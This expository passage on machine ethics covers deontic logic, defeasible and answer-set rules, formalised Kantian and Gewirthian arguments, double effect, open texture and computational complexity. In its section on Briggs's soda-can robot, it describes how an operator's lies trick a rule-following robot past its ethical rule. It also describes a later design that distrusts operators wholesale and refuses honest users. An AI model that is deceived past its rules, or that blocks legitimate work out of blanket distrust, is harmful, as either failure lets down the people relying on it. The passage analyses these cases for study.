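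A natural fix is to combine duties only if they are compatible, which blocks line 3. But the step behind Ross's paradox, which infers $\mathsf{OB}(p\vee q)$ from $\mathsf{OB}\,p$, gets around this restriction. $\mathsf{OB}(p\vee q)$ is compatible with $\mathsf{OB}\,\neg p$ for almost any $q$, so the two combine, and together they imply $\mathsf{OB}\,q$. The logicians van der Torre and Tan prevent this by letting a program combine duties only in a first phase and weaken them only in a second, so it never combines a duty it has already weakened. The program can still draw sensible inferences. For example, if Smith ought to fight or do alternative service, and ought not to fight, it can infer that he ought to do alternative service.

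### Obligations that depend on circumstances

Dyadic deontic logic gives the obligation operator two places, so that $\mathsf{OB}(B/A)$ means $B$ is obligatory given $A$. Logicians usually interpret this by ranking possible worlds from better to worse. The formula is true if $B$ holds in all the best worlds where $A$ holds.

For Jones there are four kinds of world. The best is the one where he goes and tells his neighbours, and the worst is the one where he tells them and stays at home. The other two are in between. Writing $\top$ for "no special circumstances", the first three sentences become

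$$\mathsf{OB}(g/\top),\qquad \mathsf{OB}(t/g),\qquad \mathsf{OB}(\neg t/\neg g).$$

All three are true under this ranking. The fourth, $\neg g$, only specifies which kind of world Jones is in. The four sentences are now consistent, and none follows from the others.

Jones still needs to know whether to phone. The first two formulas imply $\mathsf{OB}(t/\top)$, which suggests that he should. The third, together with the fact that he isn't going, suggests that he shouldn't. If a program is allowed to turn both into plain duties, it will derive the contradiction again.

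José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a well-known answer in 2002. In their logic, a conditional duty applies only once its condition is fixed, and ideal duties are separate from actual ones. In Chisholm's example, a man named Jones ideally ought to go and help his neighbours and tell them he is coming. Once it is fixed that he won't go, he actually ought not to tell them he is coming.

But Carmo and Jones allow a person's own decisions to fix the facts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a serious objection. Someone who has decided to break a promise would have an actual duty to apologise and no actual duty to keep the promise, even while they could still change their mind. A robot could therefore escape a duty by planning to break it. A stricter test, on which a fact is fixed only when nobody can change it any more, seems better, but then the program has to detect when that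 moment has come. The program also needs the ranking of worlds, which someone has to supply.

### Rules that give way

A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion the program withdraws when an exception or a stronger rule applies. Wright's example has two rules, that killers ought to be punished and that minors ought not to be. If a minor kills someone, strict versions of these rules conflict. If both are defeasible and the second is stronger, the program concludes that the killer ought not to be punished, while the first rule still applies to adults. A program that received the fact of the killing first and the killer's age later would change its conclusion, which ordinary logic doesn't allow.

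This depends on the second rule being stronger. Some systems set priorities automatically by preferring the more specific rule. Since all penguins are birds, the rule that penguins don't fly overrides the rule that birds do. That method can't rank the rules about killers and minors, because neither group falls entirely within the other. Wright also objects to using it in law. Suppose that killers should be punished, that all soldiers count as killers, and that soldiers should not be punished. The rule about soldiers is more specific, but it shouldn't automatically protect a soldier whose killings were war crimes. Wright concludes that courts and legislatures, not programmers and logicians, must set legal priorities.

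Moral rules usually have no such authority, and a fixed ranking looks implausible anyway. Preventing harm is more important than returning a weapon to a friend who has lost his mind, as Socrates argued, but keeping an important promise can be more important than preventing a mild harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case that no ranking of rules could settle. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live, and if she refuses, both will die. Both of her conflicting duties come from the same rule, to save one's child.

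Priorities are also the wrong tool for duties that someone has broken. The philosopher Daniel Bonevac treated puzzles like Chisholm's with defeasible conditionals, so that the duty arising from what Jones actually does takes precedence over the one derived from what he ought to do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this confuses violating a duty with having it defeated. A medical emergency can defeat a duty to meet a friend for dinner, but Jones didn't go even though nothing had defeated his duty to do so.

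### Several answers at once

Answer set programming doesn't need a priority to get started. Its solver looks for sets of conclusions that are consistent and that the program's own rules support, and it may find several. Let $k$ mean that someone has killed, $m$ that they are a minor, and $p$ that a court should punish them. Wright encodes the example as

$$\begin{aligned}
p &\leftarrow k\wedge \text{not }\neg p\\
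\neg p &\leftarrow m\wedge \text{not }p
\end{aligned}$$

As in Prolog, "not" means only that the program has no proof of what follows, whereas $\neg$ means that it is false. The facts are $k$ and $m$. To test the candidate set $\{k,m,p\}$, the solver does the following:

1. It deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate violates. The second rule requires that there be no proof of $p$, so it goes.
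2. It removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, which leaves $p\leftarrow k$.
3. It works out what follows from the facts and this rule. The result is $\{k,m,p\}$, the same as the candidate, so the candidate is an answer set.

The set $\{k,m,\neg p\}$ passes the same test, so there are two answer sets, one for each way of resolving the conflict. Wright wants a court to choose between them. The programmer then adds an exception to the rule that the court decided against, and the next run gives a single answer.

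A careless encoding can leave the case without a verdict. If the rules are instead "punish killers who aren't minors" and "don't punish minors who aren't killers", neither applies to a minor who has killed, so the only answer set contains just the two facts.

A programmer can also decide which duty prevails without anyone noticing. Wright criticises an earlier program by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia about whether to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. One of its rules made lying worse than any other action except murder. When Ganascia removed the exception, lying was unjust in some answer sets and murder was unjust in others. In Wright's view, the results only reflected choices Ganascia made while writing the code.

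Hatschka and colleagues at least make the priorities explicit. They use weak constraints, which a solver may violate by incurring a penalty. Each constraint has a level and a weight, and the solver minimises the penalties at the highest level first. If a parent has arranged to meet a friend for dinner and her child needs to go to hospital, helping the child gets level 3 and the dinner level 2. Within a level, several small duties can add up to a large one, so three duties of weight 1 balance one of weight 3.

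Hatschka and colleagues tested the method on the video game Pac-Man, using the solver to filter the moves of a trained player. One set of norms prohibited eating either of the two ghosts. Another gave priority to sparing the blue ghost, allowed the player to eat the orange one once it had eaten any ghost, and required it to stop for a move afterwards each time. Under the first set, the player ate an average of 0.013 blue ghosts and 0.018 orange ghosts per game. Under the second, it ate 0.002 and 0.043. The solver followed the norms, but the blue ghost had priority only because the researchers had decided that it should. They also found that even simple obligations could require many constraints. They acknowledge that their numbers make all obligations comparable, though Sartre's student might reasonably deny that his obligations can be compared.

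### Comparing the repairs

Choosing among these logics is easier if someone can try several on the same case. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a workbench for doing this. It has three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and concrete examples. LogiKEy expresses each logic in higher-order logic, a very general language that already has powerful theorem provers, so nobody has to build a new prover for each one. Model finders can also show that a set of sentences is consistent by finding a situation in which all of them are true.

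A LogiKEy user could enter Chisholm's four sentences, get a contradiction from standard deontic logic, replace the bottom layer with a dyadic logic and run the example again. One of LogiKEy's case studies tests contrary-to-duty reasoning on the European Union's data-protection law. No procedure can answer every question in higher-order logic, but Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often isn't a problem in practice. Users still have to judge which results are right.

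### Is a duty left over?

Suppose Sartre's student stays with his mother, and no other choice would have been better. He may still have wronged the people he didn't fight for. Philosophers call what is left of the unmet duty a moral remainder, or residue, and some treat it as evidence that genuine dilemmas exist. The argument, as Nair (2015) sets it out in *Moral dilemmas*, is that guilt is appropriate only if you ought to have done otherwise, and that in some hard choices guilt is appropriate whatever you do. It follows that in those cases you ought to have done otherwise, whatever you do.

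Not every remainder supports this conclusion. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) accepts that breaking an obligation can leave a need for explanation, apology or compensation, but denies that this makes the choice a genuine dilemma. The parent who misses dinner to take her child to hospital owes her friend a phone call, but she did nothing wrong. Guilt would be better evidence of a dilemma than an apology, but an opponent can reply that the student should feel regret, not guilt. Opponents can also hold that Sophie's only duty was to save one child or the other, which she could do. That seems right about what she should do, but it doesn't show that she owes nothing to the child she couldn't save.

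A program can be useful without settling this dispute, as long as it keeps track of the unmet duty. Gupta and colleagues' version of the student's dilemma has two acceptable worlds, one where he joins and one where he stays, and in each the other duty has lapsed. They treat Jones similarly. Once he doesn't go, the program drops his duty to go. If his choice is still open, it treats going and telling and staying at home and not telling as equally acceptable. This avoids the contradiction but fails to capture that Jones ought to go.

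Their method can do better when the programmer names the failure. In another example, a man who has borrowed a car falls ill and returns it late, and the program's answer records that he failed to return it by noon. A further rule could then require him to apologise. Weak constraints preserve less information, since the solver counts the missed dinner as a penalty but no longer lists it as a duty. Carmo and Jones's logic can represent the broken duty itself.

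Logics that tolerate conflicting duties come closest to representing a real dilemma. They keep both of the student's duties in force, so whichever one he fulfills, the other remains unmet. Wright rejects such logics because they allow a contradiction to stand when a court has to resolve it. That is a good objection in law, where a ruling can cancel the losing duty. It is weaker in ethics, where the losing duty can still call for some action. For example, a parent whose adviser mentions only the hospital may never think to phone her friend.

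## Can a whole ethical theory be written as axioms?

Code J, the utilitarian code in the hospital example, left the utilitarian reasoning to whoever wrote it. A more ambitious programmer would write down the theory itself and have a theorem prover derive the verdicts. Kant's ethics is the usual candidate, because its test of whether a person could will a maxim as a universal law looks like a procedure. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggests that a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing their maxims for consistency, but worries that the test might be vacuous and forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, therefore also considers two richer versions. One uses commonsense reasoning in which conclusions can be withdrawn, and the other treats moral deliberation like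 revising a set of beliefs.

### Singh's universal-law axiom

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote Kant's test as an axiom in Isabelle, a program for building and checking proofs. It takes about 100 lines on top of an existing Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic. A maxim is a triple $(C,A,G)$: in circumstances $C$, do act $A$ to achieve goal $G$. For example, someone short of money might adopt the maxim of borrowing on a promise they don't mean to keep, in order to get cash quickly. The test uses three definitions:

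- A person *wills* a maxim if, in every possible world where the circumstances hold, that person does the act.
- A maxim is *effective* for a person if the goal comes about exactly when that person wills the maxim.
- A maxim is *not universalisable* if it is ineffective when everyone wills it.

The axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalisable. This follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who reads Kant as ruling out maxims that would defeat their own purpose if everyone acted on them. On a rival reading, a maxim fails only if universal practice would make the act impossible. That test rules out false promises, because the practice of promising would end, but it doesn't rule out killing, which remains possible however many people do it. Singh illustrates Korsgaard's reading with a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If all mothers did this, her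 own mother might have killed her as a baby, so the maxim undermines the life she needs in order to sleep.

The restriction to well-formed maxims came from the prover. Singh discovered that the axiom leads to inconsistency if it also covers maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. The philosophical literature had not discussed this. Singh excludes such maxims with the following condition for a person $s$:

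$$\forall w\;\big(\neg(C\rightarrow G)\wedge\neg(C\rightarrow A(s))\big)\,w$$

But this formula excludes far more than that. A conditional in this logic is false only if its first half is true and its second half is false. The condition therefore requires that in every possible world the circumstances hold, the person doesn't act, and the goal isn't achieved. Such a person never wills the maxim, so it never happens that everyone wills it, and "ineffective when everyone wills it" is trivially true. As printed, the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, including harmless ones. A natural repair would require only that it be possible for the circumstances to hold without the person acting or the goal being achieved, but someone would then have to redo the proofs.

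Singh checked the axiom with Nitpick, a program that searches for small models. It found a situation where the axiom fails in the original logic, so the axiom doesn't already follow from that logic. It also found a situation where all the axioms are true, so they are consistent. Neither check would reveal this mistake, because a code can be consistent and still prohibit far too much.

Singh also ran eight tests based on moral intuition and the literature on Kant. For instance, they check that obligations apply to everyone alike, that obligations never contradict each other, and that the system can prohibit both acts that depend on conventions, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing. The logic without the axiom passed none of the tests. A 1976 formalisation by Moshe Kroy, in which an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone, passed two, and Singh's passed all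 eight. Singh developed the system against these tests, so this result mainly shows that it has the properties Singh was aiming for. None of the tests checks whether the system permits anything.

### Lies, jokes and the murderer at the door

Singh applies the axiom to two old objections to Kant, one of which is that a ban on lying would also ban jokes. Korsgaard replies that a lie works only if someone believes it, whereas a joke is meant to amuse. Singh encodes this distinction manually, defining a lie as a falsehood whose goal requires belief and a joke as one whose goal doesn't. Singh also assumes that nobody would believe a particular falsehood if everyone uttered it. Isabelle then proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

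However, the assumptions in the proof about jokes contradict the axiom. The proof assumes that the joker's maxim is well formed, but the axiom as printed prohibits all well-formed maxims. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that joking is permissible.

In the other objection, a murderer comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Critics say that Kant would forbid you to lie. Korsgaard answers that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so you would be lying to a liar, which is permissible. Singh encodes three premises for this argument: the murderer will believe you, people don't believe statements they take to be lies, and if everyone follows a maxim then everyone knows it. Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible, but according to a comment in the proof, these common-sense premises aren't used, so the result agrees with Korsgaard's verdict without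 relying on her argument.

### A new attempt in 2026

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, formalises the same reading of Kant in a new logic with operators for causing and willing. Here a maxim has only an act and a purpose. Karli considers making a false promise to repay Jan, in order to get money to travel. The logic turns this into a universal law, that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. It then supposes that Karli wills both the law and her own maxim, and looks for a contradiction:

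1. Someone else also wants travel money, so in the world Karli wills, someone makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. In that world, then, nobody believes them.
3. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it. Karli's promise would therefore not get her the money.
4. But in acting on her maxim, Karli takes the promise to be a means of getting the money, which contradicts step 3.

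The premise in step 2 is too strong because it implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's own promise would be enough, so her maxim contradicts itself even without the universal law, although the test was supposed to depend on that law. Worse, if anyone else has made a false promise, the same premises make it impermissible for Karli to borrow money honestly. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that a better version would need quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

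Olson's proof about murder does need the universal law. Karli wants to murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. If everyone who wanted a job did this, someone would murder Karli, and she wouldn't keep it. In another proof, Karli wants to never help anyone so that she has more leisure. Everyone needs help at some point to survive, and Karli has to be alive to will anything, so she can't consistently will a world without help. Following Kant, Olson treats helping as a looser duty, to help some people sometimes, while the bans on murder and false promises are strict. But the definition of obligation keeps the original maxim's purpose, so the derived duty is to help someone *in order to have leisure*.

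A logic that includes the purpose of an act can permit surgery without the written exception that a plain rule against harm would need. A surgeon and a murderer may make the same cut, but the surgeon cuts a willing patient to save their life, and that would still work if every surgeon did it.

### Principles instead of intuitions

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, also aim to spare people the work of listing moral judgements. They object to the Andersons' programs, which learned from ethicists' answers, because morally irrelevant details can sway intuitions and they see no sign that ethicists' intuitions are more reliable than other people's. They also find it odd to build machines because humans make mistakes, and then to base the machines on human intuition. Where ethicists disagree, a program that learns from them has no agreed answer to learn.

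Another of their objections fails because MedEthEx's rule uses thresholds instead of adding up scores. Hooker and Kim argue that if a company could benefit ten thousand people by having an innocent manager jailed, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this.

Hooker and Kim's alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action has a conditional form: if these reasons apply, do this. Someone who takes certain reasons to justify an act must accept that they justify it for anyone. In the notation of Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, a plan by agent $a$ to do $A$ for reasons $C$ passes only if

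$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x))\wedge C(a)\wedge A(a)\big).$$

Here $\Diamond_a$ means that $a$ can rationally believe what follows, $P$ means that what follows is physically possible, and $\Rightarrow_x$ means that $x$ treats the reasons as sufficient for the act. Suppose I steal from a shop display because I want the item and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and I could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails.

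Kim and colleagues use the principle to generate a proposition that must be true if the plan is ethical, then use evidence, such as a survey of shop owners, to determine whether that proposition is true. This avoids deriving what people ought to do merely from what they do or think. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that a machine would have to judge what is rational to believe, understand people's reasons, and imagine a world where everyone acts alike. This objection is weaker now that language models can discuss how shops would respond to mass theft, but deciding which plan to test is a harder problem.

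### The verdict depends on the wording

Victor's silence about his inexperience shows the difficulty. Here are three maxims that might describe it:

| Victor's maxim | If everyone acted on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| When a client might go elsewhere, I will keep quiet about my inexperience, to keep the work | Clients would learn to ask every lawyer about experience, and silence would stop working | Prohibited |
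| When my name is Victor and a client might go elsewhere, I will keep quiet about my inexperience, to keep the work | Few lawyers are called Victor, so clients wouldn't change their habits | Permitted |
| When I can do a job well, I will not list everything I haven't done before, to save the client's time | Clients would still save time | Permitted |

Philosophers call the trick in the middle row tailoring. Singh discusses a similar maxim, to lie for money whenever one's name is John Doe, and answers that the name isn't morally relevant. But Singh concedes that this answer requires a definition of moral relevance, which the system lacks. Singh leaves that definition to future work, perhaps using machine learning. A bad description can also make an innocent act fail the test. Suppose a man's maxim is to marry a man because he wants to spend his life with him. Critics say that sexual reproduction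 would end if everyone acted on this maxim. Kantians reply that the relevant circumstance is that he loves a man, not that he himself is a man. A program would need to understand marriage to choose that description.

Hooker and Kim require the plan to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's actual reasons. Their example is an ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. This plan passes because so few drivers are in exactly that position. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that he needs to be on time for something important. The plan based on that reason fails because the city would crack down if every ambulance driver used the siren for that reason.

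This deals with the middle row of the table, since Victor would presumably keep quiet whatever his name was. It doesn't help to choose between the other two, because both are general and Victor may sincerely believe that he is only saving his client's time. Hooker and Kim accept that people must identify the plans before a machine can test them, though they regard this as a matter of fact, not moral intuition.

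Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims so that people can't tailor them, but someone still has to describe the act. They could truthfully describe Karli's murder of Jan as "destroys a collection of cells", and it might then pass. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

The same difficulty affects another of Kim and colleagues' principles, which forbids plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans unless those people consent. McDonald imagines two guests at a party who each plan to take the last slice of brie. Whoever gets there first does nothing wrong, even though the plans conflict. Kim and colleagues could reply that each guest really plans to take the slice *if they get there first*. Since both can't be first, the conflict disappears, but only because someone has reworded the plans.

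### Gewirth's argument for rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle without testing maxims at all, from what people must accept simply because they act. His principle of generic consistency gives every agent who acts for purposes a right to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, reconstructed the argument in Isabelle. Its main steps are:

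1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, at least in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent who acts for purposes, so they all have this right.

The word "I" needs special treatment because it refers to whoever is speaking. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller count a sentence containing "I" as valid if it is true whenever anyone uses it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. This definition suits Gewirth, who wants premises that all agents must accept from their own point of view.

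The proof would not go through without three premises that Gewirth hadn't stated:

- If something is possible and is necessarily good for an agent, then, given that it is, it ought to be the case.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state can't come about.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (Gewirth had relied on the more familiar "ought implies can".)

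With these, a laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. Nitpick also found a model of the axioms, which shows they are consistent.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the issues they fixed as minor, but most of the argument's moral content is in the first premise. It takes the argument from "good for me" to "ought to be", and the obligation operator doesn't record whose point of view the "ought" comes from. Anyone who denies that my needs create duties for other people should reject this premise. Beyleveld (2012), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, reports that Gewirth's claim has met with widespread scepticism, and with the formal proof, sceptics can dispute a specific line. The premise about interference is also odd, because it implies that if an incurable disease makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with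 them.

### Double effect, clause by clause

The doctrine of double effect is a single principle, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord build it from parts of two theories. They take as given which actions are forbidden, as a duty-based theory would specify, and how good or bad each effect is, as a utilitarian would. An action then satisfies the doctrine if:

1. It isn't forbidden.
2. Its net benefit, up to a chosen time, exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.
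3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

In the trolley simulations, each death counts as −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Switching the trolley and pushing someone in front of it both pass clauses 1 to 3 and differ only on clause 4. An informal version has a fifth clause, that the agent would rather not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what would be true in other circumstances.

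Under clause 3, one machine can violate the doctrine while another that behaves identically does not. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. If one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, only that car's action violates the doctrine, even if both cars assign the same value to every outcome.

Clause 4 depends on the earlier test, which deletes every mention of the victim. Suppose a drug makes a patient nauseous for a day and then cures her. Deleting every mention of the patient also deletes the cure, so the nausea counts as a means to the cure and the doctrine forbids prescribing the drug. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord recognise that the definition becomes unintuitive when the good and bad effects involve the same object.

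The original doctrine also forbids people from throwing themselves in front of the trolley to save others, because they would be using their own deaths as a means. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes an extended version that permits this if the agent knows that it alone will be harmed. The logic then has to represent what agents believe about themselves *as* themselves, since someone could know that the tallest person on the bridge will die without realising that they are that person.

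## Why is it hard to specify moral terms and exceptions in advance?

A programmer can usually fix a faulty definition after someone notices a case like the nausea drug, which the double-effect program wrongly forbids. Getting the definition right in advance is much harder, for four reasons that are easily confused. A moral word may have no settled meaning in the new situation. A rule may need an exception that nobody thought to list. The program may lack the information about the world needed to determine that a rule applies. Even with perfect rules and complete information, finding the best action may take too long.

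### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of language open texture, and McLaren found it in the engineering code too.

Hart thought that careful drafting could reduce open texture but never remove it. People who make a rule can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in all of them. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had probably weighed its peace and quiet against the convenience of drivers, but not against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. When a child brings a toy car to the park, someone has to make that choice for the first time, and studying the word "vehicle" won't settle it.

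A program needs an answer anyway. Suppose its rule is

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Vehicle}(x)\rightarrow\text{Forbidden}(x)\big)$$

and the programmer defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. The program can now classify everything. It bans electric wheelchairs and lets in a horse-drawn carriage. The programmer has made Hart's choice about the wheelchair without ever thinking about wheelchairs.

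Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued that it can be unclear whether a rule applies even when its words clearly do. Suppose some veterans want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it seems doubtful that a rule against vehicles in the park was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose. Hart's defenders can reply that the word "vehicle" still covers the truck, and that whether to make an exception is a separate question. A programmer faces both problems and has to solve them differently, by deciding whether "vehicle" includes a toy car and by adding an exception for the truck.

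Victor's duty depends on what "informed" means, because the Missouri rule requires him to explain whatever his client reasonably needs for "informed decisions". Suppose she knows the terms of the deal, the fee and the main risks, but not that he has never handled such a transaction. Someone could call her decision informed because she understands the transaction, or uninformed because she doesn't know about his inexperience. "Harm" is also hard to define. If Victor produces a sound contract three weeks later than an experienced lawyer would have, he has harmed her if any setback to her interests counts as harm, but perhaps not if harm means getting less than she was entitled to expect.

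Philosophers call many moral words "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, gives "generous" and "selfish" as examples. A programmer might define selfishness as refusing to share one's food, but a diabetic who keeps her last glucose tablets isn't selfish. Some philosophers think the descriptive part of such a word can be separated from the evaluative part, in which case a better definition might work. Others, including Hilary Putnam and Bernard Williams, deny this. If they are right, no list of morally neutral facts will determine when the word applies.

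### Can the same fact count for an action and against it?

Exceptions are harder to specify in advance if, as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues, a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If you borrow a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to them. But if you then learn that the friend stole it from a library, Dancy thinks that reason disappears rather than being outweighed. Similarly, the fact that an action gives someone pleasure usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse.

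Dancy concludes that good moral judgement doesn't depend on a stock of principles, a view called particularism. If he is right, many of the programs described so far rest on a mistake. MedEthEx always counts a benefit to the patient in favour of an action, and a CATO factor by definition favours one side. Defeasible rules don't fully solve the problem, because a priority between two rules represents a reason that loses, and Dancy's claim is that the reason may not be there at all. (A programmer can write an exception that switches the reason off, but has to know about the exception first.)

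One reply from defenders of principles is that Dancy's examples describe the reason too loosely. The reason to return the book was that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, not just that you borrowed it from this person, and that reason doesn't disappear when you discover a theft. CATO's designers made a similar refinement. Disclosing a secret to outsiders favours the defendant, but CATO has a separate factor favouring the plaintiff when the outsiders had to keep it confidential. The fuller description may need correcting too, because Socrates's friend was the rightful owner of the weapon, yet it shouldn't be returned to him after he had lost his mind.

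Another reply comes from Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who accept that reasons vary with context but deny that this counts against principles. A principle can include the variation: pleasure counts in favour of an action unless it is pleasure in someone else's suffering. A program could apply that easily. This seems to me the weak point in Dancy's case—

variation alone doesn't show that the exceptions never run out, and particularism needs them not to. But nobody has produced a finished list either, and a programmer who has to write the exceptions down before the machine runs is in trouble even if the list is finite.

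The philosopher Brad Hooker (not the Hooker of Hooker and Kim) adds the practical objection that people would find it hard to rely on someone who follows no principles. This objection applies at least as strongly to a machine that strangers have to trust.

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how moral learning could work without principles. In 2006, Marcello Guarini tested this by training a small network on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing them to die. Each description included the motive and the consequences, and was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. He gave the network no principles, but it could still classify some new cases sensibly. Guarini concluded that some classification is possible without consulting principles. He also argued that principles best explain how people reclassify cases, such as when they change their minds about one because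 it doesn't fit with their other judgements.

The experiment is only weak evidence for particularism. A network can follow a regularity that nobody programmed, and someone might still be able to write that regularity down as a principle.

### A robot, an operator and a tower of cans

Guarini's network also had help, because people had already picked out the motives and consequences for it. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, points out that machine-ethics systems generally assume this kind of input. To show how much work it hides, he imagines a robot with a single rule that has no vague terms or exceptions: it is unethical to knock down a soda-can tower that doesn't belong to your operator. The red tower in the room belongs to someone who isn't there, and the operator wants it knocked down. The design goes through several versions:

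1. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower. The operator steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight. It ploughs into the tower, because nobody had programmed it to infer that driving forward would have that effect.
2. The programmers add the inference. The operator now tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. The robot believes everything it hears, and drives.
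3. The programmers make the robot trust its sensors over the operator's word. The operator replies that the owner has given him the tower. No sensor can check that, so the robot drives.
4. The programmers make the robot disbelieve everything an operator says after an unethical order. The tricks stop working, but an honest user who mixed up two towers can't explain the mistake, and the robot becomes useless.

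In every version, the rule and the deduction from it are fine, but the robot knows too little about physical consequences and other people's minds. To treat the operator fairly, it would have to find out whether he knows the rule, whether he realises his command will destroy the tower, and whether he wants to go ahead regardless. Briggs suggests the robot could object aloud that going straight would knock the tower over. This would give an honest operator the chance to apologise, but a dishonest one could lie again, and the robot would have to judge his reliability from his own statements.

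Adding more inference rules creates its own problem. The red tower might stand behind another tower, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. If the robot can also throw things and repaint towers, there are many more possibilities. Briggs connects this with the frame problem, which is how to work out which consequences of an action matter without going through all the ones that don't. He recalls a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which one robot fails because it misses an obvious implication of its action, its successor gets stuck deducing irrelevant implications, and a third gets stuck listing the implications it should ignore.

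The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed letting a human override a military robot's ethical controls and recording who did so. Briggs thinks this would also help when the robot has too much to compute. The override wouldn't protect the red tower, though, if the person using it is the one playing tricks.

People bring a lot of background knowledge to moral rules and hardly notice they are doing so. Charisi and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called Cake or Death, in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. No moral philosopher would call that a dilemma, but engineers face a serious question about which of these obvious judgements a machine must have.

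### How long would the right answer take?

Suppose a machine had all this knowledge. Stenseke imagines a utilitarian machine with an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any outcome. If the machine has to choose one action out of $n$, it consults the oracle $n$ times and picks the best. But actions can be combined, and the value of a combination needn't be the sum of its parts. Two medicines can each help a patient and be lethal together. The machine then has to compare

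$$2^n-1$$

combinations. If the order of the actions matters too, and no action is repeated, the number of plans is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{n!}{(n-k)!}.$$

| Available actions | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about $6.6\times10^{18}$ |

A machine that checks a billion plans per second would need about 210 years for the last entry. If the values can be anything, the machine has to check every plan, because any unchecked plan might be the best. Real situations are usually easier. Giving one patient a painkiller rarely changes the value of reading to another, so a machine can often plan for the two separately.

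Working out which rules would be best if everyone followed them is also computationally hard. Stenseke treats this as a problem in game theory, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Finding an equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no algorithm can solve such a problem quickly on every input.

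This belief is still unproved. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. So the NP-hardness results still mean what they did when Stenseke wrote.

A stronger assumption has fallen. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c>0$. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

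$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support. One of them implied that no algorithm could find $k$ people in a network who all know each other much faster than by checking every group of $k$. Such bounds may still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes, but proving them would require another argument. The post adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem to which Stenseke compares choosing the best combination.

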